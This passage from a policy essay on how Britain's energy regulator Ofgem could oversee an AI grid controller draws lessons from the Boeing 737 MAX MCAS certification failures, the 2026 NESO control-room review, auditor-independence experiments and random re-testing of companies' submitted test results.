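The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with a fixed-rule control system called MCAS, shows the danger of weak technical oversight. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and it could do so repeatedly. Boeing originally limited each movement to 0.6 degrees and later raised the limit to 2.5. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but its key certification engineers did not. For the battery controller, this would be like raising the cap from 4 MW to about 17 MW without telling the people who had approved it.

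The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, with about 45 FAA staff overseeing a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a fault in MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. In 2021 the US transport department's inspector general concluded that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

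Delegation on this scale is tempting because the company knows more than the regulator. Ofgem faced a milder version of this problem after the extreme heat of June 2026, though that case concerned control-room staff rather than AI. Ofgem's *Terms of Reference for Review of Energy System Operation* (2026) record that NESO issued an emergency instruction on the power link to the Netherlands and asked for emergency assistance over a link to France. Ofgem's *Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* (2026) then required NESO to examine its decisions, its record keeping and how secure the grid had been.

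Whistleblowers had also reportedly alleged poor record keeping and improper influence on control-room decisions. Ofgem's *Reviews of system conditions and operation at the end of June* (2026) confirms that NESO commissioned the outside investigation into these allegations. EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026) reported in October that the investigators had found no evidence that staff were told to suppress records, and that Ofgem was still examining workplace culture. The investigators' finding may well be right, but Ofgem would be in a stronger position if it had chosen and paid them, and if its own engineers could reconstruct a sample of the decisions.

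Experimental evidence shows that it matters who pays an assessor. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plant owners normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. Software is harder to measure than air pollution, but Ofgem could use the same arrangement by having companies pay into a fund, assigning the assessors itself and repeating some of their tests.

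Another concern is that staff may go easy on companies they hope to join, though the evidence is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their SEC cases, perhaps to show their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. An engineer who approves controllers is arguably more like the examiner, since a lenient decision directly benefits a future employer. Ofgem could require two people to sign each approval and bar staff from handling cases that involve a company they are discussing a job with. The NRC, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, has long limited how many years each can spend at one site.

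The government's plans for Ofgem could make it harder for the regulator to stay independent. DESNZ wants Ofgem to move from a "confrontational stance" towards "partnership and collaboration" with companies, while still acting without hesitation when they perform badly. Closer contact would help Ofgem's engineers learn how controllers work, but they would find it harder to suspend a controller they had spent a year helping to improve. Somebody else should therefore make that decision.

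### How much a regulator needs to know

There is a good argument that Ofgem should not try to match the companies' expertise. The company chose the controller, earns money from it and understands it best, so it should have to prove that the controller is safe. Ofgem's staff would then need only enough skill to challenge the proof. Britain's nuclear regulator works broadly like this. A site's owner writes the safety case, and inspectors examine parts of it in depth. Ofgem similarly says that companies using AI should be able to demonstrate appropriate confidence in how their systems perform.

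The company should bear the burden of proof, and challenging its evidence takes fewer people than producing it. Suppose the company submits 30,000 test results and Ofgem's staff rerun 60 chosen at random. They have a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 5% of the reported results are wrong, but only a 26% chance if 0.5% are wrong. A small team can therefore deter widespread misreporting, and it can improve its odds of finding errors by choosing the tests that matter most, such as those with low frequency and nearly empty batteries.

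But rerunning tests cannot reveal a scenario that nobody included. The FAA's engineers could have checked every calculation for a 0.6-degree movement without learning that the real figure was 2.5 degrees. Noticing what is missing requires knowing how such systems fail, and that knowledge is the main reason a regulator would hire its eight specialists.

Until Ofgem has its own staff who can assess the evidence for going beyond the 10 MW stage, it could keep the controller there, where an engineer still has time to correct even the worst fault. Approval would then depend less on judging the model.
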